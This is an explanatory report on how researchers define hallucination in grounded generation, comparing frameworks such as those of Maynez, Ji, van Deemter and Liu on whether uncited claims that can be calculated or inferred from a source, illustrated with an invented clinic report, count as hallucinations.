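# Precision errors and logic errors in grounded generation: are uncited but derivable claims hallucinations?

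## Answering from sources, and the claims in dispute

In grounded generation, a language model writes text that should be based on documents or data supplied to it, not on what it learned in training. A lawyer may give the model a contract and ask which clauses deal with late payment, or a search engine may fetch several web pages and have the model combine them into one answer. Google Cloud's developer guide *Grounding API* defines grounding as "the ability to connect model output to verifiable sources of information", which may be web pages, map data or a company's own files. An output's source is the documents or data against which someone judges it.

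Researchers usually call output a hallucination when it contradicts the source or goes beyond it, although *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) states that the term "lacks a consensus definition across the research community". One disagreement concerns claims that the source does not state but that a reader can work out from it, such as a total or a percentage change. Models often write these derivable claims without a citation. Some evaluators accept them as supported, and others count them as errors.

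### How a model answers from documents, and how others check the answer

In the simplest arrangement, a model answers one request from one document. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a Google DeepMind benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) with 1,719 prompts of this type in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a user's request, and an instruction to answer from the document alone. In one prompt, the document is a French hospital's study of pregnancy in women over 40, and the user asks for a summary of the outcomes across three kinds of complication.

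In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step first picks out passages that seem relevant and places them in the prompt. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) collected nearly 18,000 answers that six models from 2023 wrote using source material in the prompt. For everyday questions, the models received three retrieved passages per question. Sources can also include structured data. In another task, the models wrote an overview of a restaurant from its record on the review site Yelp, which contained fields for details such as parking and wifi, along with up to three customer reviews.

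Human annotators then read every answer beside its source and marked the words that conflicted with the source or had no basis in it. For example, one user asked how to prepare for an ultrasound. A retrieved passage recommended weeks 20 to 32 for 3D ultrasounds and weeks 24 to 30 for the best pictures. The model advised an appointment between weeks 20 and 32 "for the best pictures", and the annotators marked a conflict. Two people labelled each answer independently. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained an error and 78.8% of the time on which words to mark.

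Annotation by hand is slow, so many evaluations now use a second language model, called a judge. The judge, or another model before it, often splits the answer into claims, which are single statements that can be true or false. *VeriGraph* (2026), a paper on software agents that analyse data, uses a typical procedure. One model splits the final answer into the smallest factual claims that make sense alone, leaving out rhetoric and hedging. The system then looks up candidate evidence for each claim, and a judge decides whether the evidence supports it. The score is the share of claims that are supported.

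The way an answer is split can change its score. Suppose an answer reads "The bridge opened in 1932 and cost £4 million", and the source gives the year but no cost. A judge who scores whole sentences fails the entire answer, while one who scores individual claims passes one of the two. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a study of hallucination benchmarks, make the general point that the splitting method determines the denominator of the score, and that results from different methods are not directly interchangeable.

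### Supported, contradicted and unsupported claims

One of the judge prompts that Jacovi and colleagues publish contains a toy source of two sentences, to the effect that apples are red fruits and bananas are yellow ones. It is enough to show the three relations a claim can have to a source:

- "Apples are red" is supported. A claim is supported when the source states it or when it follows from the source.
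- "Bananas are green" is contradicted. A claim is contradicted when it is incompatible with what the source states or with what follows from it.
- "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported. The source has nothing on prices, so it neither supports the claim nor contradicts it.

The same prompt has a further label for sentences such as "Enjoy your fruit!", which make no factual claim and need no backing.

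Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) express the distinction in symbols in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. R ⊨ c means that the reference text R provides sufficient evidence for the claim c, and R ⊨ ¬c means that R contradicts c. A claim is unsupported, in the sense just given, when neither holds. Lacking support is a weaker condition than being contradicted. The toy source supports neither the claim that the banana is green nor the claim that it is cheap, but it contradicts only the first.

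Usage varies, which causes confusion. Belikova and Rykov use "undetermined" for a claim that the evidence leaves open. *VeriGraph* instructs its judge to mark a claim unsupported if the evidence is missing, unrelated, contradictory or too weak, so the green-banana and cheap-banana claims would get the same label. From here on, "unsupported" excludes contradicted claims.

All three labels concern faithfulness, which means that the output agrees with the source, whether or not the source is right. Factuality means that the output agrees with the world. If a guidebook misprints the height of Everest as 8,489 metres, an answer that repeats the misprint is faithful but false, while one that gives the correct 8,849 metres is factual but unfaithful.

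The two standards also differ when a model adds something true that the source lacks. Niu and colleagues give the example of a model saying that a restaurant takes credit cards when the restaurant's record has no information about this. They label such additions as hallucinations, even though they may be true, because models often get detailed facts wrong, partly through outdated knowledge, and because models in this type of application are usually told not to add facts without a reference. Niu and colleagues also tag these passages separately so that people with other needs can count them differently. Valjakka and colleagues object to using the strict standard on general-knowledge questions with short reference answers, where it penalises a correct answer for a correct extra detail. They accept that faithfulness is often the right goal when a model works from documents.

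The distinction between faithfulness and factuality does not settle whether derivable claims are hallucinations. People can agree that a calculated total is true and that faithfulness is the right standard, but still disagree about whether the total is faithful to a source that never states it, because they define "supported" differently.

### An invented source and eight sentences

A small example makes the disputed cases easier to compare. Suppose that a clinic's annual report contains the following three sentences and nothing else:

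> The clinic saw 1,240 patients in 2024 and 1,550 in 2025. About a third of the 2025 patients were under 18. The night ward closed in March 2025.

A user gives this source to several models and asks how the clinic has changed. Among the sentences in their answers are these:

- (A) It saw 1,550 patients in 2025. (The sentence has no citation.)
- (B) Patient numbers rose 25%. (The sentence has no citation.)
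- (C) Patient numbers rose 20%.
- (D) 517 of the 2025 patients were under 18.
- (E) Patient numbers fell in 2025.
- (F) The rise followed an advertising campaign.
- (G) It saw 1,550 patients in 2025. (The sentence cites a document that does not say so.)
- (H) It had no night ward at the end of 2025.

A claim is uncited if it has no reference attached, whether or not the source supports it, and miscited if it has a reference that does not support it.

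The question is whether an uncited claim is a hallucination when the source does not state it but a reader can infer or calculate it from the source. Reiter raises a closely related question in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, drawing on research into automatic notes of medical consultations. These notes can contain inferred statements that are likely but not certain to be true. He lists them as a borderline case and leaves open whether they are hallucinations.

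Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) argue in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* that a choice between "supported" and "unsupported" hides differences a reader would want to know about. For example, a source might read "The cat sat on the mat". Answering "a mat" when asked what the cat sat on is quotation. The claim that the cat is able to sit is a deduction from the event. The claim that an animal sat on the mat depends on a premise the source does not state, that cats are animals. All three would normally pass as supported, but they do not all deserve the same scrutiny, and the difference could matter a good deal when the premise is less familiar.

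Published instructions for judges differ on how much inference they allow. In the prompt that two of the three judge models used in the first version of FACTS Grounding, Jacovi and colleagues tell the judge to mark a sentence unsupported unless the document offers "straightforward, indisputable evidence" for it, and to use no outside knowledge unless it is truly trivial. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generate test conversations and use a model to check that the supposedly sound parts are sound. They tell that model to count reasonable inferences as grounded, even if no single sentence in the document contains them. The FACTS Grounding prompt also leaves some room for inference, since it allows a judge to combine several excerpts as evidence. Calculated figures would rarely have come up anyway, because the benchmark's task writers had instructions to avoid mathematical and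 logical reasoning.

### Why the answer matters

The practical issue for users is how much checking an answer still needs, and Sarkar and colleagues observe that readers rarely have the time, expertise or motivation to audit every claim. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) supports this with a small study in which 12 undergraduates used nine AI systems and judged the accuracy of the answers. Although their task was to judge accuracy, the students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the in-text references on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5. The sample was small, the systems date from July 2025, and mouse movements are an imperfect measure of attention.

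References affect readers even when nobody opens them. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which the presence of sources made people more confident in their own answers. Those who verified the sources became better at telling when they could rely on the system, though some over-reliance remained. If most readers never follow a reference, omitting one from a derivable claim will seldom change what they do. But the few who want to check a calculated figure must find the numbers behind it and guess which calculation the model performed. A citation to the right page would help them only with finding the numbers.

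The label "hallucination" also implies a seriousness that may not fit every case. Reiter points out that a consultation summary which wrongly reports that the patient was vomiting could lead to bad care, whereas the same mistake about the patient's wife probably would not. A system with more errors can be preferable to one with fewer if its errors do less damage. A hospital deciding which system to buy would learn little from a count that treats a correct but unexplained percentage the same as an invented symptom.

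Whether a judge accepts derived claims directly affects how models score. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the earlier benchmark's all-or-nothing rule, under which a single ungrounded claim makes the whole answer "not accurate". An answer with nine claims copied from the document and one calculated from it scores 1 if the judge accepts the calculation and 0 if not. If the score were instead the share of supported claims, rejecting the calculation would lower it only from 100% to 90%. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a model that does calculations for its readers could therefore rank below one that only copies. In the grounding results of December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9%, GPT-5 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, each give or take 2.1 points, so a rule change that affected one answer in a hundred could reorder the three if it fell mainly on one of them.

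The consequences may extend beyond model rankings. Tang and colleagues note that developers now use judge models to score training data and to decide whether a model is ready for release. If a judge rejects every derived figure, developers would have a reason to train their models not to derive figures, even when the user wanted the calculation.

### Working definitions of precision error and logic error

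The disputed sentences might be sorted into two groups, those that are too exact or badly documented and those that are wrong. "Precision error" and "logic error" are convenient names for these groups, but they are not standard terms. Belikova and Rykov describe more than a dozen labelling schemes, with categories such as "reasoning error", "contradiction" and "baseless information", and none of them uses this pair. "Precision" also has another meaning in the field. Niu and colleagues use it for the share of the passages flagged by a detector that really were hallucinations.

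In this report's working definitions, a precision error is a claim that is compatible with the source but gives a more precise figure than the source supports, or lacks a derivation or citation. A logic error is a claim that contradicts what the source states or entails, including the wrong result of a calculation.

An example adapted from Sarkar and colleagues illustrates precision errors. Their invented company report gives total revenue as $847.2 million. If the report had instead said "about $850 million", an answer of "$847.2 million" would be a precision error, because the source doesn't support the extra digits. An answer that gave revenue per employee without showing the division would also be a precision error, as would one that copied the revenue figure exactly but didn't cite the report. The definition therefore covers accurate statements as well as invented digits.

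The second definition can also cover errors that involve no faulty reasoning. It counts the ultrasound advice in *RAGTruth* as a logic error because weeks 20 to 32 conflict with the passage's weeks 24 to 30 for the best pictures. However, the model probably combined two neighbouring figures by mistake.

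## How extrinsic hallucination is defined

Researchers usually divide hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. A correct derivable claim, such as sentence B in the clinic example ("Patient numbers rose 25%"), contradicts nothing in its source. It should therefore be extrinsic if it is a hallucination at all, and whether it is one depends on how "extrinsic" is defined. Since 2020, authors have used the word for material from outside the document, for claims that the document leaves open, and for claims that conflict with a model's training data.

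### Unsupported words in summaries

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an influential early definition, developed for automatic summaries of news articles. It treats a summary as hallucinated if the summary contains words "not supported by the input document", but exempts paraphrases and "any information that can be inferred from the document". Sentence B is not a hallucination under this definition, because a reader can calculate the 25% from the two patient counts. The paper's introduction is slightly stricter and describes extrinsic hallucinations as information "not directly inferable" from the document. The paper does not explain how direct an inference has to be, but a single division would presumably qualify.

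Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it misuses material from the source document, and extrinsic if it adds material that is not in the document. Their main example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just become the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions Khan, London and the office of mayor, but does not confirm that Khan had ever held the office, so the phrase is an intrinsic hallucination. Another system gave Goldsmith the first name "Nigel", which appears nowhere in the article, so the name is an extrinsic hallucination.

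Neither label requires a contradiction. Maynez and colleagues also describe an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of President of the United States without linking the two. A journalist who then writes "President Obama" has produced an intrinsic hallucination, even though the phrase is true and nothing in the article conflicts with it. Similarly, "The night ward closed because patient numbers rose" would be intrinsic because the clinic's report mentions both events but does not connect them.

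To measure how common hallucinations were, Maynez and colleagues took 500 BBC articles and five one-sentence summaries of each, four from neural systems and one by a BBC journalist. Three trained annotators compared every summary with its article and marked the hallucinated words. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three had marked at least one word in common. Of each system's summaries, 73% to 79% contained a hallucination. Extrinsic hallucinations appeared in 63% to 72% and intrinsic ones in 17% to 20%.

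The journalists did no better, with hallucinations in 76.9% of their summaries, most of them extrinsic. This is because the dataset uses the introductory sentence of each article as the summary and the rest as the document, and journalists often put facts in the introduction that they do not repeat later. Professional journalists wrote these summaries, so a rate this high clearly reflects something other than falsehood.

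Annotators then used Wikipedia and Google Search to check whether the systems' hallucinated summaries were true, and few were. For the best system, BERTS2S, 26.9% of summaries were faithful and another 7.8% were unfaithful but true. Maynez and colleagues report that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. This probably overstates the error rate for individual claims. The annotators judged each summary as a whole, and it counted as true only if all three agreed, so a summary with one correct addition and one invented name would fail. The systems also date from 2020 or earlier and were far weaker than current models.

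Maynez and colleagues argue that background knowledge can make a summary richer, and that hallucinations are acceptable when they lead to better summaries that are still factual.

### Neither supported nor contradicted

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), whose wording many later authors use, defines an extrinsic hallucination as output that "can neither be supported nor contradicted by the source", and an intrinsic one as output that contradicts the source. In the survey's example, the source reports that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have started. A summary that dates the Ebola approval to 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds that China has started COVID-19 vaccine trials contains an extrinsic one, because the source has no information about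 China.

Ji and colleagues present these categories as following earlier work, including that of Maynez and colleagues, but they define the boundary between them differently. "President Obama" and the night-ward sentence are intrinsic under Maynez and colleagues' definition, because they recombine material from the document, but extrinsic under Ji and colleagues' definition, because the document neither confirms nor contradicts them.

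The definition also depends heavily on the word "supported", which Ji and colleagues do not define. When they discuss summaries, they adopt the definition of Maynez and colleagues but leave out the exemption for inferred information. They explain the China example by noting that the source does not mention the trials, which might suggest that a source supports only what it states. But several of the automatic measures they review test whether the source entails the summary, meaning that the summary must be true if the source is. For text generated from data tables, they describe extrinsic hallucinations as "extra information irrelevant to the input". Their example is a claim about a basketball team's last seven games in a report based on the statistics of one game. A percentage calculated from the table would be relevant to the input, so it would not fit this description.

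Other works fill the gap differently. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) restates the definition as output "neither entailed nor contradicted by the sources", under which B is not a hallucination. A later survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), describes extrinsic hallucinations as information "not present in the ground truth". Taken literally, this would include B, since the 25% figure appears nowhere in the clinic's report. But the survey also describes such content as impossible to verify against the source, and anyone with the report can verify B. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) requires both that the input lack the information and that no accessible source can verify it.

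### Van Deemter's logical scheme

A more exact account of these relations comes from van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, who builds it from formal logic. He starts with systems that turn structured data into text. The input in his example is a set of facts about a restaurant x:

Type(x) = Restaurant ∧ Food(x) = Italian ∧ Price(x) = Low

The symbol ∧ means "and". Van Deemter then compares the input with the output in up to three steps:

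1. Does the input entail the output (input ⊨ output)? If not, the output contains something that does not follow from the data.
2. Does the output entail the input (output ⊨ input)? If not, the output leaves something out.
3. If neither entails the other, does the input entail the negation of the output (input ⊨ ¬output)? If so, the two contradict each other.

Provided that neither the input nor the output contradicts itself, there are five possible results:

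| Result | Input ⊨ output | Output ⊨ input | Input ⊨ ¬output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | Yes | Yes | No | "x is an affordable Italian restaurant" |
| Too weak | Yes | No | No | "x is an Italian restaurant" |
| Too strong | No | Yes | No | "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" |
| Independent | No | No | No | "x is a veggie restaurant" |
| Contradictory | No | No | Yes | "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" |

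Van Deemter uses the examples to show which cases earlier definitions treat alike. Dušek and Kasner (2020) call anything that does not follow from the input a hallucination, and anything missing from the output an omission. They would describe both the "veggie" and "Norwegian" outputs as hallucination plus omission, although only the "Norwegian" one contradicts the data. Ji and colleagues classify contradictions separately, but they would call both the "affordable veggie Italian" and "veggie" outputs extrinsic, even though the shorter one also omits the price and cuisine. Van Deemter objects to grouping these cases together because different kinds of misinformation carry different risks.

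Maynez and colleagues' definition would group even more outputs together. It counts all three outputs that the input does not entail as hallucinations, and their division by origin does not separate the contradictory one from the others. "Norwegian" would count as extrinsic because the word does not come from the data.

The scheme gives clear results for the clinic example. The clinic's report entails B, since 1,550 is 25% more than 1,240. B does not entail the report, since many other pairs of numbers differ by 25%. B is therefore "too weak", meaning only that it leaves information out. Sentence F ("The rise followed an advertising campaign") is independent, because the report entails neither F nor its negation, and F does not entail the report.

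The distinction between "too strong" and "independent" outputs matters little to the dispute about derivable claims, because it depends on what the output omits, and almost any single sentence omits most of its source. Van Deemter notes that a summary should follow from its source but cannot be expected to contain everything in it. For individual claims, the scheme reduces to three relations: supported, contradicted and unsupported, with "supported" now meaning "entailed".

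Entailment is harder to judge in ordinary language than in this notation. Even the Norwegian example is a contradiction only if we assume that a restaurant serves one type of food. Van Deemter asks whether "It's a warm day" follows from a temperature above 22°C, and suggests that automatic tests of entailment may be unable to handle such vague statements. He also describes a pilot study of advertisements in which some generated texts contained information that was not in the input but that a reader could infer "with high probability". He leaves open whether these additions are hallucinations.

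### From the source to the training data

The definitions so far mostly compare an output with a source. Many uses of chatbots have no such source, because the user asks a question and the model answers from what it learned in training. As these uses became common, researchers extended the existing terms to cover them.

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) gives an intermediate definition, in which extrinsic hallucinations are outputs that "cannot be verified using the provided source context or external knowledge bases". This is more lenient towards true additions. For example, one summary of the Goldsmith article correctly gave the year of the election as 2016, which Maynez and colleagues counted as extrinsic because the year was not in the article. Under the 2023 definition, the year would not be a hallucination if an encyclopedia confirmed it.

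Weng (2024), in *Extrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs*, defines the term in relation to the model's training data, writing that output "should be grounded by the pre-training dataset". Searching that dataset for every answer is impractical, so Weng treats it as a proxy for world knowledge. In practice, this means that output must be verifiable against external knowledge.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) formalized the change by redefining an extrinsic hallucination as output that is "not consistent with the training data", and an intrinsic one as output that is "not consistent with the input context". Bang, Ji and co-author Pascale Fung had also worked on the earlier survey, and they present the new categories as an adaptation of the survey's to large language models.

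Examples from Bang and colleagues show how much the new standard differs from factuality. If a document in the prompt places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and a model asked where they were held according to the document answers Paris, the answer is true but is an intrinsic hallucination. A model whose training data ended in September 2023 answers that the most recent Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. This was out of date by December 2024, but Bang and colleagues do not call it a hallucination because it matches the training data. A model that describes a non-existent Hong Kong bookshop produces an extrinsic hallucination because its training data cannot have contained the shop.

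The redefinition also widens the intrinsic category, which now includes text "not supported by the original input query" as well as contradictions. F, which Ji and colleagues classify as extrinsic, therefore becomes intrinsic, and the night-ward sentence becomes intrinsic again. F could arguably be both, because Bang and colleagues keep a version of the older wording, under which the input can neither support nor refute an extrinsic hallucination. A model's training data would also probably contain nothing about the clinic's advertising.

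Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) apply the new categories to existing data in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* They test whether measures of a model's uncertainty can predict its hallucinations. Their intrinsic test uses the RAGTruth annotations, including those of passages that merely lack support. They warn that a comparison of results across benchmarks "partly compares definitions rather than methods".

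The older and newer senses are both still in use. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites both Maynez and Ji for the distinction, but describes extrinsic hallucinations as those that "contradict the training data or external reality". The October 2025 survey that refers to information "not present in the ground truth" still uses the source as the standard. A month later, *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) applied the term to information not grounded in the model's training data. A reader cannot interpret a reported rate of "extrinsic hallucinations" without knowing which sense the paper uses.

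### False in a reference world

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to bring the competing meanings under one definition. In their opening example, a model receives the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and is asked where Holmes lives. It replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while one who studies general-knowledge questions might not, because it is true.

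Their solution is to make each evaluator state what counts as true. The evaluator specifies four things:

- a reference world W, which may be a document, a database or the position on a chessboard, together with the rules that apply to it
- a view function V, which determines how much of that world the model can see
- a conflict policy P, which determines what prevails when sources disagree
- a truth function T, which marks every claim as true, false or unknown

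Let x be the input, y the output and C(y) the set of claims in the output. The output is a hallucination if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y), given W and P. An output with no false claims is not a hallucination, however many unknown claims it contains.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with Freedonia, a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film. A retrieved document says that Freedonia has no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that two million people live in the country. The claims about the capital are false, but the population is unknown. If the model had given only the population, its answer would not have been a hallucination under this definition, although Ji and colleagues would have called it an extrinsic one.

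This makes it difficult to accept Liu and colleagues' claim that their definition includes the earlier ones. Ji and colleagues define extrinsic hallucinations as claims that the source leaves open, and the new definition excludes these by default. An evaluator can include them by choosing suitable rules. In their example of a news summary, Liu and colleagues treat the article as a "complete and authoritative description of the events". If the clinic's report were complete in this sense, an advertising campaign that it does not mention would not have happened, and F would be false. But the same rule would make it false that the clinic treated anyone for a broken arm, and few sources are complete enough to justify such a rule.

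A related benchmark, *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), treats missing evidence more strictly. Models answer questions about grid-based game worlds, chess positions and sessions on a computer terminal. Of the 529 terminal questions, 107 test for "uncertainty overclaim", or giving a definite answer when the context is insufficient. The benchmark classes this as a type of hallucination, even though its definition of hallucination leaves out unknown claims. This may be because a definite answer falsely implies that the evidence settles the question. On that reading, F might also count, since the model asserts it without qualification in an answer that is meant to rest on the report.

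Liu and colleagues treat derivable claims more straightforwardly. One claim in their chess example is that White can capture Black's queen in one move. A description of the board would not normally state this, but the truth function derives it from the position and the rules. If an evaluator treats the clinic's report in the same way, B is true.

### The percentage and the advertising campaign under each definition

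The main definitions classify B and F as follows:

| Definition | B: "Patient numbers rose 25%" | F: "The rise followed an advertising campaign" |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Not a hallucination, because a reader can infer it | Extrinsic |
| Ji and colleagues | Not a hallucination if "supported" includes inference; otherwise extrinsic | Extrinsic |
| *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* | Not a hallucination, because the source verifies it | Extrinsic, unless an external knowledge base confirms it |
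| Van Deemter | Too weak, but entailed | Independent |
| Bang and colleagues | Not a hallucination if "supported" includes inference; otherwise intrinsic | Intrinsic, and arguably extrinsic too |
| Kalai and colleagues | Not a hallucination | Extrinsic only if it is false or conflicts with the training data |
| Liu and colleagues | True | Unknown and so not a hallucination, unless the source counts as complete |

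The definitions differ far more on F than on B. Depending on the definition, F can be an extrinsic hallucination, an intrinsic one or not a hallucination. B is a hallucination only if "supported" means "stated", and there is little reason to read it that way. Maynez and colleagues expressly reject that reading. Applied consistently, it would also make every paraphrase a hallucination, including any summary written in its author's own words.

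An example from Kalai and colleagues also counts against it. They describe intrinsic hallucinations as contradicting the user's prompt, and illustrate them by asking models how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is one, but DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten separate trials. The prompt does not state the number, so a wrong answer can contradict the prompt only if the prompt's content includes what a reader can work out from it. It would be odd to accept this for wrong counts but treat the correct count as unsupported.

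None of these definitions mentions citations. Sentence B has the same status with or without a citation, so a missing citation would have to be a different kind of fault.

Even if inference is allowed, there is disagreement about which inferences to allow. Maynez and colleagues classify "2016" in the Goldsmith summary as extrinsic, although the article says that the current mayor will step down "next year", and a reader who knew that it dated from 2015 could work out the year of the election. Presumably they do so because the text does not include its own date. "President Obama" also depends on a fact from outside the document, that Obama held the office. These inferences need an unstated premise, while B needs only arithmetic. Sentence H ("It had no night ward at the end of 2025") is harder to classify, because it follows from the closure in March only if the ward did not reopen before the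 end of the year.

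## When a source supports a claim it does not state

An evaluator who accepts that a source can support claims it does not state must still decide which inferences count as supported. Researchers have tried to settle this with tests based on ordinary speech, on logic, and on what a typical reader would infer.

### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, propose a test based on native speakers' intuitions. If a listener would accept the sentence "According to the clinic's report, patient numbers rose 25%", the report supports the claim.

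Let s be a claim, t the time at which someone makes it, and P a set of passages from a larger collection. The pair (s, t) is attributable to P if and only if a "generic hearer" would affirm "According to P, s" to a level of confidence that the evaluator chooses. The time matters for claims such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", whose truth depends on the date. The full framework, called Attributable to Identified Sources, also requires the system to supply P along with the claim.

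The test works only on a claim that makes sense by itself. In the main example, a user asks a chatbot to name George Harrison's first solo album and then asks how old he was when it came out. The chatbot answers "he was 25 years old". An evaluator first rewrites this as "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released", which means the same thing without depending on the conversation. Linguists call the rewritten sentence an explicature. If the chatbot had answered "the band was The Beatles", the evaluator would have no claim to check, because the conversation does not establish which band "the band" refers to.

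The source in this example is a short biography. It gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, but not his age. Subtracting the years gives 25, and his birthday had already passed by November, so he was 25 when the album came out. Rashkin and colleagues accept the claim as attributable. They point out that understanding "his album" in the claim also takes some common sense. The reader must assume that "his" refers to Harrison, which is reasonable because George is usually a man's name and musicians release albums.

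Their second example requires more from the reader. The source says that the theatrical edition of *The Fellowship of the Ring* runs for 178 minutes, *The Two Towers* for 179 and *The Return of the King* for 201. The claim is that the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but Rashkin and colleagues point out that the reader must also know that the trilogy consists of these three films, and assume that all three figures refer to theatrical editions, although the source specifies the edition only for the first. They do not say whether the total is attributable, and present both examples as cases that annotators may find difficult.

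The annotation instructions are stricter than the definition suggests. Annotators must apply the test without any assumptions beyond what the text conveys. Taken literally, this excludes the 558 minutes, because the source never states which films make up the trilogy. Annotators also receive two wordings of the test, and consider whether "according to the news article" or "the provided news article says" could accurately introduce the claim. These wordings may give different results for derivable claims. Most people would probably accept "according to the report, patient numbers rose 25%", but some would object to "the report says that patient numbers rose 25%", because the report contains no such sentence.

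The generic hearer is also an idealisation. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators differ in culture and expertise, and they had five people judge each example. Annotators could flag and skip an example if its source required expert knowledge to understand. This is sensible for collecting reliable labels, but the resulting scores provide little evidence about specialist inferences.

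### Why logical consequence is the wrong test

A stricter alternative is logical consequence, the relation in van Deemter's scheme, which requires the claim to be true if the source is. In *Defining Textual Entailment*, Korman, Mack and colleagues examine this and several related definitions and conclude that none matches what people mean when they say that one text implies another.

Logical consequence is too loose a test of support, because a statement that cannot be false follows from every statement. "Oswego is the capital of New York" implies that El Paso either is or is not the capital of Texas, although the two statements are unrelated. Mathematical theorems cannot be false either, so the clinic's report would support Fermat's Last Theorem. A source that contradicts itself would support every claim. If the report gave the 2025 total as 1,550 on one page and 1,505 on another, it could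 not all be true, and any claim would follow from it, including the one about the advertising campaign in sentence F.

One remedy is to count only deductions that use the source. The clinic's report would then no longer support Fermat's Last Theorem, but a page listing the axioms of a mathematical theory would still support every theorem provable from them, including theorems that nobody has proved yet. Korman and colleagues ask how a user would react if a search engine answered a question about prime numbers with a list of axioms. The axioms imply the answer, but the user would learn nothing from them.

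Logical consequence also excludes conclusions that readers reasonably draw. "There are Algerians in Paris" does not logically imply "There are Algerians in France", because Paris could have belonged to another country. Readers supply the geography without noticing. They also draw conclusions from what a writer leaves out. "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived" would still be true if everyone had survived, but readers reasonably conclude that some passengers died, because otherwise the writer would have written "all".

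### What a typical reader would infer

Research on textual entailment began well before current language models and started from what readers infer. In a competition organised by PASCAL, a research network, computer programs received pairs of short texts and decided whether the second followed from the first. Dagan, Glickman and Magnini set out an early definition for the competition in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). Under this definition, a text entails a hypothesis if people who interpreted the text in the usual way could infer the hypothesis from it. The definition assumes ordinary understanding of language and "common background knowledge".

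The organisers accepted conclusions that were very probable but not certain. For example, one text described a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis was that he died in 1993. The organisers marked the hypothesis as entailed because the context suggests that he died in the year of the shooting, although he could in theory have been badly wounded and died of his injuries in 1994. To limit disputes, they told annotators to leave out examples in which the inference was plausible but not clearly very probable.

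Whether anyone could define the boundaries of this relation was an open matter from the start. The workshop held a panel on what constitutes textual entailment, and the organisers wrote that the definition was "clearly not mature yet". A later version, from 2009, asked whether a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis was most probably true. Korman and colleagues show with counterexamples that this version still draws the line in the wrong place:

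- A person who reads "Lions are dangerous" could infer that they are reading something. The inference comes from the act of reading, and the sentence about lions does not support it.
- "Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath" implies that Charles does not have ablutophobia, an extreme fear of bathing. Hardly any reader would think of this, so they would not actually infer it.
- "John entered a million-ticket raffle" makes it extremely probable that John lost. It does not imply that he lost, because someone must win and nothing in the sentence rules him out.

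Under their own definition, a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would be justified in inferring the meaning of the hypothesis from the meaning of the text. The change to justified inference matters for derivable claims. Most people who read the clinic's report would not calculate a percentage, so B might fail a test of what readers actually infer. But a reader who can divide 1,550 by 1,240 has everything needed to justify inferring B.

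An inference can be justified even when its source is false. Korman and colleagues give the example of someone who reasons from "The moon is made of green cheese" to "The moon is made of cheese" without believing either. Similarly, the guidebook that misprints Everest's height as 8,489 metres supports the false claim that the mountain is under 8,500 metres.

### Four limits on derivability

A definition based on justified inference still leaves the evaluator to decide which outside premises the inference may use, how many steps it may take, how certain the conclusion must be, and who the reader is.

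Without some restriction on outside premises, every claim would be derivable. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) describes a well-known objection to treating incomplete arguments as logical deductions. Any argument becomes valid if one adds the premise "if the stated reasons are true, then so is the conclusion". For example, F follows from the clinic's report together with the premise "if patient numbers rose by 310, an advertising campaign came first". Nobody would accept that premise unless they already believed F. An acceptable premise therefore needs independent support, as there is for the location of Paris or the contents of a film trilogy. The FACTS Grounding judge prompt permits outside knowledge only if it is truly trivial, so it would allow the first fact but perhaps not the second.

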